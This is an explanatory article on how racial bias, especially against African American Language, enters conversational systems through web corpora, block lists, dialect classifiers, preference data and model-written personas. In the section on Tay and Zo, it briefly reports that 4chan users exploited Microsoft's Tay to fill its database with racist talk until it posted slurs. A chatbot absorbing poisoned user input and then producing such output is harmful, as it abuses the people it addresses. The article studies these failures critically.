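# Racial bias in the training data of conversational systems

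## How a conversational system is trained and how race appears in its data

A conversational system is a program that converses with people in text or speech. The term covers both the scripted chatbots of the 1960s and today's assistants. Developers build today's assistants on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. Racial bias can enter such a system through anything it learns from, including web pages, example conversations, and the judgments of whoever grades its replies.

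Race is a social category, and its boundaries differ between countries. A person whom Americans call Black may be classified differently in Brazil, and "Asian" usually refers to South Asians in Britain and East Asians in the United States. A dataset that sorts people by American categories therefore can't be applied unchanged to users elsewhere. Most research comes from the United States and concerns Black Americans and the language many of them speak. There is less evidence on Asian, Arab, Hispanic and Indigenous people.

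### African American Language

African American Language (AAL), also called African American English or African American Vernacular English, is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) describes its speakers as "many, but not all, and not exclusively" Black Americans. AAL varies by region, generation and situation. Linguists have treated it as a rule-governed system, rather than as deficient English, since William Labov's work in the early 1970s.

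An invented message from a tenant to an assistant shows some of the grammar: "My landlord be coming in my apartment when I'm at work. He don't never call first. He wrong for that, right?" The uninflected "be" in the first sentence marks a habit, so the landlord has entered repeatedly. "He wrong" leaves out "is", which linguists call copula deletion. "Don't never" uses two negatives to express one negation. In mainstream American English, the variety that US schools and media treat as standard, the tenant might write that the landlord keeps coming in and never calls first. A reader who takes "be coming" for "is coming" will think of a single visit about to happen and give different advice.

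The message contains these features more densely than ordinary speech usually does. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, drew 100 stretches of five turns each from recorded interviews with AAL speakers. They used only interviews where the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. A linguist marked five grammatical features. Thirty-seven of the stretches contained none of them, and habitual "be" appeared in 14 of the 500 turns. A short text by an AAL speaker may therefore contain no grammatical features of the variety.

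### The stages of training

Commercial developers usually don't publish their data recipes, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The stages of training are easier to see in the Olmo 3 family of models, because the Allen Institute for AI released its data, code and intermediate versions.

Training begins with a pretraining corpus, a large body of text from which the model first learns to predict words. Much of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this archive over-represents wikis, news sites and blogs, and is heavily skewed towards English. Developers then apply filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which texts stay. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team building the model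 of that name started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality. In one example of how the team used such scores, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

Suppose the tenant had posted the message on a forum. A language filter might not recognise it as English, since such tools are unreliable for minority dialects. A block list, which drops any text containing a listed word, might remove the whole page because of a word in somebody else's comment. A quality classifier might score it low because it does not resemble the writing the developers chose as good examples. Deas and colleagues found that most of the 16 filtering methods they tried kept mainstream text more often than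 AAL.

The surviving text goes into pretraining. The model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates the probability of each one from those before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the following sum as large as possible across the corpus:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is the token to predict, and the k tokens before it appear after the bar. Every token adds one term to the total, so a kind of writing counts in proportion to how much of it is in the corpus and how often the developers repeat it. If sentences like "my landlord be coming" are very rare, the model can predict them badly with almost no effect on the total. The objective also doesn't take content into account. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model fresh from this stage reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including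 toxic ones.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example dialogues, each a prompt with a reply to imitate. The Olmo 3 version tuned for ordinary chat used about 2.15 million prompts, about 302,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Where the existing replies came from older models, the team replaced them with replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The tenant's message could therefore appear unchanged as a prompt, paired with a reply from another company's model. If that model misread the habitual "be", or always answered in mainstream English, the new system would learn to do the same.

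Preference data comes next. It records which of two replies was better, traditionally as judged by a rater, a person paid or recruited to compare them. For the tenant, one reply might address repeated entry without notice, while the other, longer and more polished, might discuss a single visit. A rater who does not know the grammar could well pick the second. The groups of raters are often small. Ziems and colleagues mention a dataset from Peking University that relied on 28 annotators. The Olmo 3 team used no human raters at this stage, so no person had to decide whether the preferred reply reflected what the user meant. For many pairs, the team labelled a large model's reply as preferred and a much smaller model's reply as rejected. For others, it used a GPT model to judge the replies.

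In the classic method, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies, and then adjust the conversational system so that its replies score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, which was used for Olmo 3, adjusts the system directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. With either method, the system learns consistent biases in the comparisons. Earlier research summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that reward models often give lower scores to text in AAL.

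De Timmerman and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write the next turn in each of their 100 conversations 50 times. An automatic classifier found at least one of the five AAL features in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, compared with 14% of the turns people had spoken. Gemini with reasoning was the best of the three at detecting the features when asked to (an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect) but used them least. The team suspects that the pretraining and preference data cause the gap, though the experiment examined only the models' output. It also covered small models from 2025, and the human figure comes from just 100 turns.

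A reply in mainstream English is not necessarily worse. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which AAL-speaking evaluators liked text chatbots less as the density of AAL features in the replies rose. The tenant needs the system to interpret "be coming" correctly, but may not want it to repeat the phrase back.

### How race shows in text that does not name it

The tenant never mentions race, but the message carries a signal of it. *Let's Talk About Race*, a 2018 paper on chatbots by Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, uses the term race-talk for all conversation in which race matters, openly or implicitly. Race-talk includes dialect, history and culture as well as racist talk.

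Dialect can trigger judgments that an explicit mention of race does not. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which models produced comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named the group, but negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. Searching a dataset or a reply for racial terms would miss the judgments triggered by dialect alone.

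Personal names work in a similar way. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), a study of 19 models, reports that names and dialect change the labels models give a text. Arab- and Black-associated names drew negative character stereotypes. Hispanic-associated names drew assumptions of poverty and higher ratings for cognitive ability. Names associated with all the minority groups, including Asian names, drew lower ratings for self-discipline. The usual check, comparing a small sample of labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal such shifts. This matters for training as well as research, because developers now use models to label and grade data.

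Cultural references also signal race. In 2017, Schlesinger and colleagues told Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music. When they asked what Zo had found out about the group, it answered only "Choctaw". The members are of Cayuga and Ojibway descent; the Choctaw are a different people, from the southeast of the continent. The researchers' explanation is that Zo statistically associated the band with Indigenous nations in general and returned the most closely associated name.

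Race also appears in text through descriptions of groups, and it matters who wrote them. A corpus can contain a great deal about a community but little by its members. Ziems and colleagues warn that quality filters make this worse by favouring outsiders' accounts, which are often misinformed, over those of insiders. The same word can be an insult from one speaker and an expression of kinship from another, and this difference is lost when a collector removes information about the author and setting. Text that appears to be AAL can also be misleading. Deas and colleagues traced some of it to corporate social media accounts, and found that their automatic detector also picked out lists of search terms and rappers' names.

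*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four ways of indicating a user's race to a model: a first name, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit label. Whether a model is found to be biased depends on which one the tester uses, so a test that finds no bias with names is not evidence that there is none with dialect.

### Three kinds of harm

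Stereotyping means repeating a fixed, usually demeaning picture of a group. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) told three models to play an African American from a given city telling their life story. The stories often featured poverty, gangs and absent fathers, with basketball or the army as the way out. Some also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. Dunlap and McCoy read only ten interviews per model, and the models are small and no longer recent. Automatic sentiment scores do not detect such stereotypes, because a stereotyped story can still have a positive tone. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models' sentences averaged between 0.146 and 0.260, slightly more positive than the 0.135 average for real speakers and Twitter users.

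Worse service means that a system is less useful to some users than to others. The tenant whose landlord keeps letting himself in, but who receives advice about a single visit, has suffered this harm even if the reply is courteous. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which models that processed AAL routinely distorted the sentiment of the user's text and failed to respond appropriately to the context. When people have to go through such a system to get a job or a public service, its poor understanding can prevent them from getting it.

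The third harm, absence from the data, leaves a system able to say little or nothing about a group's life and culture. Schlesinger and colleagues found that Zo recognized many white, male electronic bands but had difficulty identifying many Black hip-hop artists. They based this finding on their own conversations with Zo and did not count what its database held. Absence can also be partial. Hip-hop lyrics put AAL into a corpus, but lyrics are a performance, and a model trained on many lyrics and few everyday conversations learns little about how a tenant would ask for help in AAL.

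### Biased data and biased systems

A dataset is biased when its contents or labels leave out, misrepresent or disfavour a group, and a system is biased when its behaviour does the same. Bias in a dataset often contributes to bias in a system, but either can occur without the other.

African American Language is scarce in pretraining corpora, yet Gemini with reasoning recognised its grammar very well, so scarcity did not prevent the model from recognising it. Training data may also include racist remarks for good reason. Schlesinger and colleagues want developers to gather many kinds of race-talk, including conversations in which someone challenges another person's racist remarks. A system could learn from these conversations how to respond, but a filter that deleted every page containing an offensive sentence would remove them.

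A system can produce racially skewed results even under a race-blind approach, which leaves race out of the inputs. Schlesinger and colleagues describe how Amazon offered one-day delivery in major US cities almost exclusively to white neighbourhoods. Amazon said that race played no part in its algorithm, which picked postal codes with many Prime subscribers. Because housing in those cities is segregated, this rule led to unequal service, even if the subscriber counts were accurate.

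To trace how a system treats its users back to a stage of training, researchers have to change the data at that stage, train again and compare the results. They cannot establish how the system will treat users by counting what a corpus contains, or identify the stage at fault by testing the system alone. Outsiders with enough computing power can run this comparison on Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues released what went into each stage. For most commercial systems, only the developer can run it.

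## Whose words are collected

A conversational system learns to talk from the text its developers gather, so their choice of sources determines whose way of speaking it handles best. That choice went wrong with two Microsoft chatbots in the 2010s.

### Tay and Zo

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and several other platforms in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and expected it to get smarter as more people talked to it. While it ran, Tay kept adding its users' conversations to its main database. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, users of 4chan, a message board infamous for hateful attacks, exploited a weakness in the program and filled the database with racist talk. In less than 24 hours Tay was using slurs for Black people and posting anti-Semitic material. Other developers of Twitter bots were astonished that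 Microsoft had apparently not used a block list. A list might have stopped some of the slurs, but Tay would still have learned from people who wanted to teach it racism.

Zo's poor knowledge of Black hip-hop artists and its "Choctaw" answer about A Tribe Called Red both came up in ordinary, non-hostile conversations with Schlesinger and colleagues in 2017. Zo first replied that it did not know the group, and the researchers asked it to look the group up. A few turns later it was still on topic, which was hard for a chatbot at the time, and it failed only when it had to say something about the group. The researchers' follow-up question contained a typing error ("what did you thing?"), which may have contributed to the failure.

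Schlesinger and colleagues argue that a database will mostly record white culture unless its builders ask whose culture it records. Researchers have since examined the text of several large web corpora.

### Where web text comes from

Common Crawl, the archive behind most pretraining corpora, is not a random sample of the web. Ziems and colleagues explain that its crawler started from a list of addresses that volunteers supplied in 2008 and collects part of what it can reach from there. A small, active minority of users also writes most of the web, and these users come disproportionately from rich Western countries.

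*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a corpus of 365 million documents from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so some of this English text was machine-translated. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a rough guide to the writer's, since a Nigerian newspaper can rent space in an American data centre, but foreign hosting is unlikely to fully explain such large gaps.

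The choice of websites also affects how a corpus portrays a group. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model built on a language model trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that each asked it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". The team then counted emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group, and found that 73.2% of those near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles, at 4.5 points, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. The researchers did not retrain the model on different sources, so the study shows only a correlation between the corpus and the model's answers. They also doubted that developers could control many kinds of bias at once by choosing websites.

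### How a classifier detects dialect

Dodge and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify which of 365 million documents contained African American Language (AAL), because there were too many to read. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) introduced the classifier, and most later counts of AAL in training data depend on it.

The classifier was trained on Twitter messages from 2013 that included location data. Blodgett and colleagues matched each message to a US census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and looked up the proportions of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these proportions over all of each user's messages. Removing advertising, retweets and accounts with large followings left 59.2 million messages from 2.8 million users.

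They then fitted a statistical model with four categories of language, one for each census group. It assumes that every message mixes the four categories, in proportions that tend to resemble the make-up of the places the user writes from, and that each word comes from one category. At the start nobody knows which words belong where. The fitting procedure goes through the collection again and again, reassigning each word to a category k with a probability proportional to

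(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + απ_uk) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of the category. N_wk is the number of times the word is currently assigned to category k, N_k is the total number of words in k, V is the size of the vocabulary, and β is a small constant that prevents zeros. The second fraction measures how much the message already leans towards the category. N_mk of the message's N_m words are in k, and π_uk is the group's share of the population in the user's neighbourhoods. The constant α, which the team set at 10, controls how strongly the neighbourhood counts. The model can therefore still place a message from a user in a mostly Black area in another category, if its words are typical of that category.

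The resulting Black-aligned category matched what linguists know about AAL. The spelling "talmbout", for "talking about", was about 810 times as probable there as in the other categories. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, 30 were more typical of this category than of the others. The exception was "brotha", which is now in general use. Habitual "be" followed by a verb was about 12 times as frequent in messages from users the model aligned with AAL as in those it aligned with white users.

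Web documents have no location, so the classifier estimates how much of the text belongs to each category from the words alone, taken one at a time and regardless of order. The tenant's message about the landlord would provide little evidence, because its spelling is conventional, everybody uses the words "be", "coming" and "wrong", and the classifier cannot detect the missing "is". The classifier can therefore miss AAL that differs from mainstream English only in grammar.

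It is weaker still for other groups. Words from Spanish and other foreign languages ended up in the Asian category, which correlated only weakly with where Asian Americans lived (0.29, against 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three categories). Blodgett and colleagues treated the Asian category as partly a catch-all and were also unsure what the Hispanic category represented. When they assembled text for further research, they left out users whose language showed more than a trace of either category.

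Dodge and colleagues used this measure to classify 97.8% of C4's documents as white-aligned English, 0.07% as AAL and 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned English. The last figure is not a sound estimate of how much Latino Americans contributed, given the doubts about the Hispanic category. The method gives no usable figure for Asian Americans.

### How much African American Language corpora contain

Deas and colleagues ran the same classifier over 12 open corpora and counted a document as AAL when that was its most likely category. They used samples of 250 gigabytes for the four largest corpora. The table shows some of their results.

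| Corpus | Documents | Share classified as AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sampled) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sampled) | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

Deas and colleagues included FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, as a baseline. RedPajama-v2, by contrast, has had relatively little filtering. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is rough. They give a margin of 0.09 percentage points either way, and the counts they print for the sample (684,099 documents out of 176 million) would make the share 0.39%.

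The team concludes that AAL is underrepresented compared with US demographics. The shares are tiny, but a share of documents cannot be compared directly with a share of the population. Many Black Americans do not speak AAL, and those who do often write in mainstream English, particularly at work. De Timmerman and colleagues found that even in conversation, AAL speakers often go several turns without using its characteristic grammar. The corpora also include patents, manuals and pages by writers outside the United States. A fair comparison would require knowing what proportion of all public English writing is in AAL, which nobody has measured.

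The classifier's errors matter more. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts it had picked out. The raters saw AAL features in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of AAL between 0.5 and 0.6. The proportion fell as the classifier grew more confident, to only 23.0% above 0.9. That last figure is based on roughly a hundred texts, but a good detector would show the opposite trend. The classifier's design suggests that this happens because ordinary words lower a text's score, so a page consisting only of rappers' names and search terms can score higher than a real conversation.

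Weighting the raters' judgments by the number of documents in each score range gives an estimate that about 42% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contain AAL features. The classifier assigned 280,604 C4 documents to AAL, but only about 60,000 of them scored above 0.5, and the raters checked none of the rest. They also did not check documents the classifier had rejected, so the amount of AAL it missed is unknown. The true share in C4 could be lower or higher than 0.07%, but AAL would be common only if the error were very large.

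### Text that only resembles African American Language

Even a correct count would not show whether the AAL in a corpus resembles the way people talk. About 12% of the C4 documents classified as AAL share at least eight consecutive tokens with a large collection of hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a minimum, because the collection is incomplete and lyrics often appear online with altered spelling. But eight tokens can be as few as five or six words, and some matches may be stock phrases.

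The raters also thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they saw AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. They took 70% of these to be machine-generated. The rest, about 15% of the texts with AAL features, included posts from company accounts borrowing the style ("Ball out by clicking the link below") and forum posts that used many AAL features for effect. Some of these judgments may be wrong, since raters in an earlier study by the same group judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human.

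The finding on stereotypes is much weaker. The team reports that 24.5% of the AAL texts left in C4 after filtering reinforce stereotypes of AAL or its speakers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.75 for the presence of AAL features, 0.62 for native authorship and −0.02 for stereotypes. Each pair of raters had on average only about 14 texts in common for the stereotype question, and the team had deliberately left the term undefined to hear personal views. The raters may have held different but reasonable opinions about what demeans their community. Either way, 24.5% cannot serve as an estimate of how much stereotyped text the corpus contains.

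The raters also commented that some texts flagged as AAL were in Hawaiʻi Creole, a separate language that shares some features with AAL. A developer who used the classifier to find more AAL would collect these texts and mislabel them. The classifier also has no category for Hawaiʻi Creole, so it would not help a developer who wanted to represent speakers of that language.

Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the representation of African American Language more than filtering does, since transcripts of everyday speech are rare online. Social media posts are an alternative source. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) note in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that Black and Hispanic Americans were markedly over-represented on Twitter in its early years. A corpus with many early tweets would therefore contain more of their writing than one built from news and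 patents. But people on social media often use language to perform an identity for an audience, and they may write quite differently when asking an assistant about a lease.

### Who speaks in dialogue data

Most web pages are not conversations, so to teach a system how people take turns, developers have used Reddit threads, film and television scripts, chats written for the purpose, and logs of people using assistants. Researchers know less about the speakers in these sources than about the websites in C4.

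Reddit accounts are pseudonymous and do not state anyone's race. A collector could run a dialect classifier over the threads, but it would be prone to all the errors just described. Reddit users have also influenced corpora that contain no threads. OpenWebText, for example, consists of web pages they linked to, and Deas and colleagues found AAL in 0.03% of its documents.

Subtitles from American television series with many Black characters can supply a good deal of AAL, but they record what scriptwriters thought the characters would say. Blodgett and colleagues mention an earlier AAL corpus that combined tweets and hip-hop lyrics with subtitles from *The Wire* and *The Boondocks*. Writers can get a character's speech wrong, particularly when they write as someone of another race. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) recounts an experiment in which Black and white Americans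 first described themselves and then imagined themselves as another race. The descriptions by people imagining they were Black contained the most stereotypes. The participants were ordinary online workers, and a scriptwriter who is Black or knows the community well may do better.

When people write chats specifically for a dataset, developers can at least ask them who they are. OpenAssistant Conversations, a project of the German non-profit LAION, drew on more than 13,000 volunteers writing in 35 languages, with half of the data in English. Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of them identified as male and that their median age was 26, but these figures do not cover race. Later projects recruited more widely. The University of Oxford sought paid participants from 33 underrepresented countries for its PRISM dataset, and Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries for its Community Alignment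 dataset. A list of countries does not show how many participants were, for example, Indigenous or Black, and "underrepresented" in these projects mostly refers to how little a country appeared in earlier datasets.

Logs of real conversations, such as WildChat, most closely resemble what a system will face. They contain the typing errors, half-finished questions and changes of language that invented chats leave out. But they include only people who already use such systems and whose conversations end up in a dataset. LMArena, a website where volunteers chat with two anonymous models and pick the better one, covers 96 languages, but the great majority of its conversations are in English. Ziems and colleagues warn that such open platforms tend to attract researchers and AI enthusiasts.

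Systems that handle AAL poorly may also end up collecting less of it. Deas and colleagues cite interview research in which Black users found that language technologies lacked cultural knowledge and suspected that developers had overlooked AAL speakers. People who expect a system to misunderstand them may rephrase their questions in mainstream English or stop using the system. Its logs would then contain less AAL than its users speak, and a system trained on them would have little chance to improve. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

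### Dialogues and personas written by models

People write dialogue slowly and expect to be paid for it, so developers increasingly have models write it. Stanford's Alpaca, an early example, was trained on instructions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had generated. To add variety, a developer can have a model first invent a persona (a short description of an imaginary user) and then write that user's side of a conversation, which makes the dialogue depend on the assumptions about people built into the model.

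Cheng and colleagues tested these assumptions in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions by imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. The team then looked for words that appeared significantly more often in each group's descriptions than in those of white personas. For combinations such as Latina women, the words also had to appear significantly more often than in descriptions of men.

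The models gave white personas blue eyes and freckles. They described Asian women as "petite" and "almond-shaped", Latina women as "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and Black women as having "strength" and "resilience". Middle Eastern personas wore headscarves and were religious. Words such as "culture" and "heritage" marked several of the non-white groups, as if their members thought mainly about their origins. Almost all of the descriptions were flattering, and GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1.

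Cheng and colleagues also counted words from a published list of stereotypes and found more in the models' personas than in descriptions people wrote in response to the same prompts. Such lists have limits, since GPT-3.5 used words from the Black stereotype list, mainly "tall" and "athletic", more often for white personas than for Black ones. The study's prompts also encourage clichés because they name a race and ask for a self-portrait. A developer who asks a model to play a customer seeking a refund may get a less stereotyped result.

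Later studies found similar patterns in newer models, although the patterns depended on the model and the prompt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models stereotyped Hispanic, Middle Eastern and nonbinary personas most. The models also switched language only when playing Hispanic personas, even though many Hispanic Americans mainly speak English. How the prompt introduced the persona made a significant difference. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) used two psychological questionnaires to measure aggression and submissiveness in companion characters whose race was stated in the prompt. Three models played the characters: Ministral-14B, Qwen 3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano. Racial differences in aggression varied between the models, and some portrayals matched historical stereotypes.

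When a prompt doesn't specify race, models can leave out almost everyone who isn't white. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a matching person for each, including the person's race. Over ten runs, GPT-4o made 99.0% of these people white and 0.05% Black, or less than one Black person per set of 826. GPT-3.5 made 88.6% white, 7.3% Latin, 3.1% Asian and 1.0% Black. When the team changed the answers to maximise the score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with hostility and unconventional behaviour, GPT-4o's share of white people fell to 90.4% and its share in the "other" racial category rose from 0.3% to 7.0%. GPT-3.5 shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Both models date from 2024, and their successors may behave differently. A developer who asks for thousands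 of varied users without specifying race could receive an almost entirely white population.

Researchers do not always specify whose words they collect. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of studies that use invented personas, found that 43% of the studies aimed at an undifferentiated "general population" and only 17 papers gave race or ethnicity as an attribute.

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, address another weakness of model-written dialogue, its uniform style. They describe the simulated user in most such datasets as a single average person who writes long, well-punctuated messages in standard language and never uses dialect. Their system takes existing conversations, including real WildChat logs, and assigns each a persona from a bank of about 743,000. A model rewrites the user's messages in that persona's style without changing the request, and a model then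 writes new replies. The resulting dataset contains about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

Stereotypes appeared in the first personas the team generated. Swiss people were mostly watchmakers or software engineers, and people from Asia and Eastern Europe often worked in agriculture. The team therefore drew occupations at random, independently of region. A separate model that checked the finished personas flagged only 0.2% for more than trivial stereotyping. This is limited reassurance, because Cheng and colleagues found that stereotypes in personas can read like compliments, which a model may not flag.

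The model derives each persona's writing style from age, education, native language and familiarity with technology, so the data reflects the model's assumptions about how less educated people or non-native speakers write. The profile has fields for region and native dialect but none for race. Doan and colleagues present the dialects only as a way to vary style and do not claim that they are authentic.

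The replies could also carry stereotypes into a new system. The model that writes them sees the persona's background, but the stored conversation contains only the messages. Doan and colleagues chose this arrangement so that a system would learn to adapt to how a user writes. If the model answered a persona more simply or more suspiciously because of where that persona came from, the new system could learn to associate the user's writing style with the poorer reply. Testing for this would require training one system on replies written with access to the persona's background and another on replies written without it, then comparing how they treat the same users. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which describes another method for generating training conversations, acknowledges that invented personas can encode stereotypes and states that it did not evaluate demographic bias.

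Building personas from real people's writing may help. *Synthia* (2025) describes personas based on public social media posts. The personas matched the distribution of opinions in real populations more closely than purely invented ones did, and performed more evenly across demographic groups. *Synthia*'s developers caution that the personas reflect the patterns in the posts. Groups that post little, or whose posts the collector omits, will be as scarce among the personas as in the source.

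## How filters decide which text is kept

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that an English-language filter alone kept 28.2% of a large pool of web text, and that the steps used to build one open corpus, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. Developers do much of this filtering with block lists, language identification, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. All of these tools can remove text by or about some racial groups at a higher rate than other text, even though none takes a writer's race as an input.

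### Block lists

Schlesinger and colleagues describe wordfilter, an open-source block list for Twitter bots that throws out a draft tweet if any part of a word matches an entry. An entry for a slur against South Asians also blocks "Pakistan", which begins with the same four letters. Wordfilter's creator, Darius Kazemi, said he was "willing to lose a few words like 'homogenous' and 'Pakistan'" so that fewer slurs would get through.

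Schlesinger and colleagues object that blocking the word "Pakistan" makes a country and its diaspora invisible. Matching only whole words would solve this problem, but they also argue that the harm a word does depends on its history and on who is speaking. They quote the writer Gloria Naylor, who recalled how Black people in her grandmother's living room took the n-word from white speakers and made it a name for the complex human beings they knew themselves to be. A list blocks this use along with the insult, and it misses racist remarks that contain no listed word. They conclude that developers should build chatbots that can handle conversations about race, because racism remains after the words are removed. They did not build or test one.

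Their argument is mainly about what a chatbot may say. When developers apply a word list to training data, each match matters more, because one word can remove a whole page.

### C4 with and without its list

The makers of C4 filtered documents with a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions. In one of the first audits of a web corpus, Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made with every filter except this one. The list had removed 42% of the documents labelled as AAL and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned. Deas and colleagues later repeated the count for AAL.

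| | Without the list | With the list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | about 8% |
| Documents labelled AAL | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

Both teams used the Twitter-based dialect classifier, and it is unclear why one found 42% and the other 37%. Both figures are several times the overall rate.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the classifier identifies AAL. The classifier labels a text based on its individual words, and it is likely to count a reclaimed spelling of the n-word, which is on the list, as evidence of AAL. Pages labelled AAL would then contain listed words more often than other pages, whoever wrote them. Song lyrics also contribute. Nearly 15% of the AAL-labelled documents overlapped with hip-hop lyrics before the list was applied, and 12% did afterwards, which implies that roughly a fifth of the AAL-labelled documents removed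 by the list overlapped with lyrics.

The list also changed the grammar of the remaining AAL. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier to look for 17 grammatical features, and all became less frequent after filtering. The most common had been the missing "is", as in the tenant's "He wrong for that", and it became far less common. No entry on the list concerns grammar, so this feature must have occurred on pages that also contained listed words. Since AAL varies by region and class, Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may affect some speakers more than others.

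Even without the block list, only 0.11% of documents were labelled AAL, compared with 0.07% when it was used. C4's other rules had already cut 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million. Among other things, these rules dropped lines without final punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. Informal writing often lacks full stops, and the tenant's message has only three sentences. The rules may therefore have removed a good deal of AAL, but the audit by Dodge and colleagues covered only the block list.

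Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, science, law or politics. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more strongly associated with removal than words for racial and ethnic groups. The team advised against using block lists on web data at all.

The C4 list flags mentions of Western people more often than mentions of people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in the West, such as African Americans. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), who call the second group "post-colonial", measured this in *What Are They Filtering Out?* by linking names in Common Crawl pages to a database of 10.8 million people. The list flagged sentences containing 2.3% of the mentions of Western men and 1.6% of those of post-colonial men. For women, the figures were 4.2%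 and 3.0%. This doesn't contradict the finding that the list removes text in AAL, because the people studied were prominent enough to be in the database, and others had usually written the sentences about them.

A different list can reverse the pattern. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried a version of Hatebase, a list of racist and misogynist terms, and it flagged text about post-colonial people slightly more often than text about Western people (0.6% against 0.4% for men, 0.9% against 0.5% for women). Its most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", so filtering with it would remove sentences about the history of slavery.

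In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of those that mentioned Central Americans, the C4 list had flagged 99.3%, and a toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus had flagged 8.1%. These percentages suggest that sexual vocabulary, which makes up much of the C4 list, caused most of the matches. They don't measure the risk of removal, because they leave out every sentence that no filter flagged.

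### Language identification

A language identifier estimates the probability that a document is in English, usually from short sequences of letters. Developers keep the document if the probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.99 for C4, 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.5 for Meta's first LLaMA model, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the developers used different tools.

A language identifier trained on mainstream text may assign lower confidence to other varieties of English. Deas and colleagues found that the identifier used for RefinedWeb gave lower scores to web pages labelled as African American Language (AAL) than to mainstream ones, which is consistent with earlier work by Blodgett and O'Connor. Some AAL passed even C4's strict threshold, so *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) overstates the problem when it warns that a confidence threshold would filter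 out all non-standard English.

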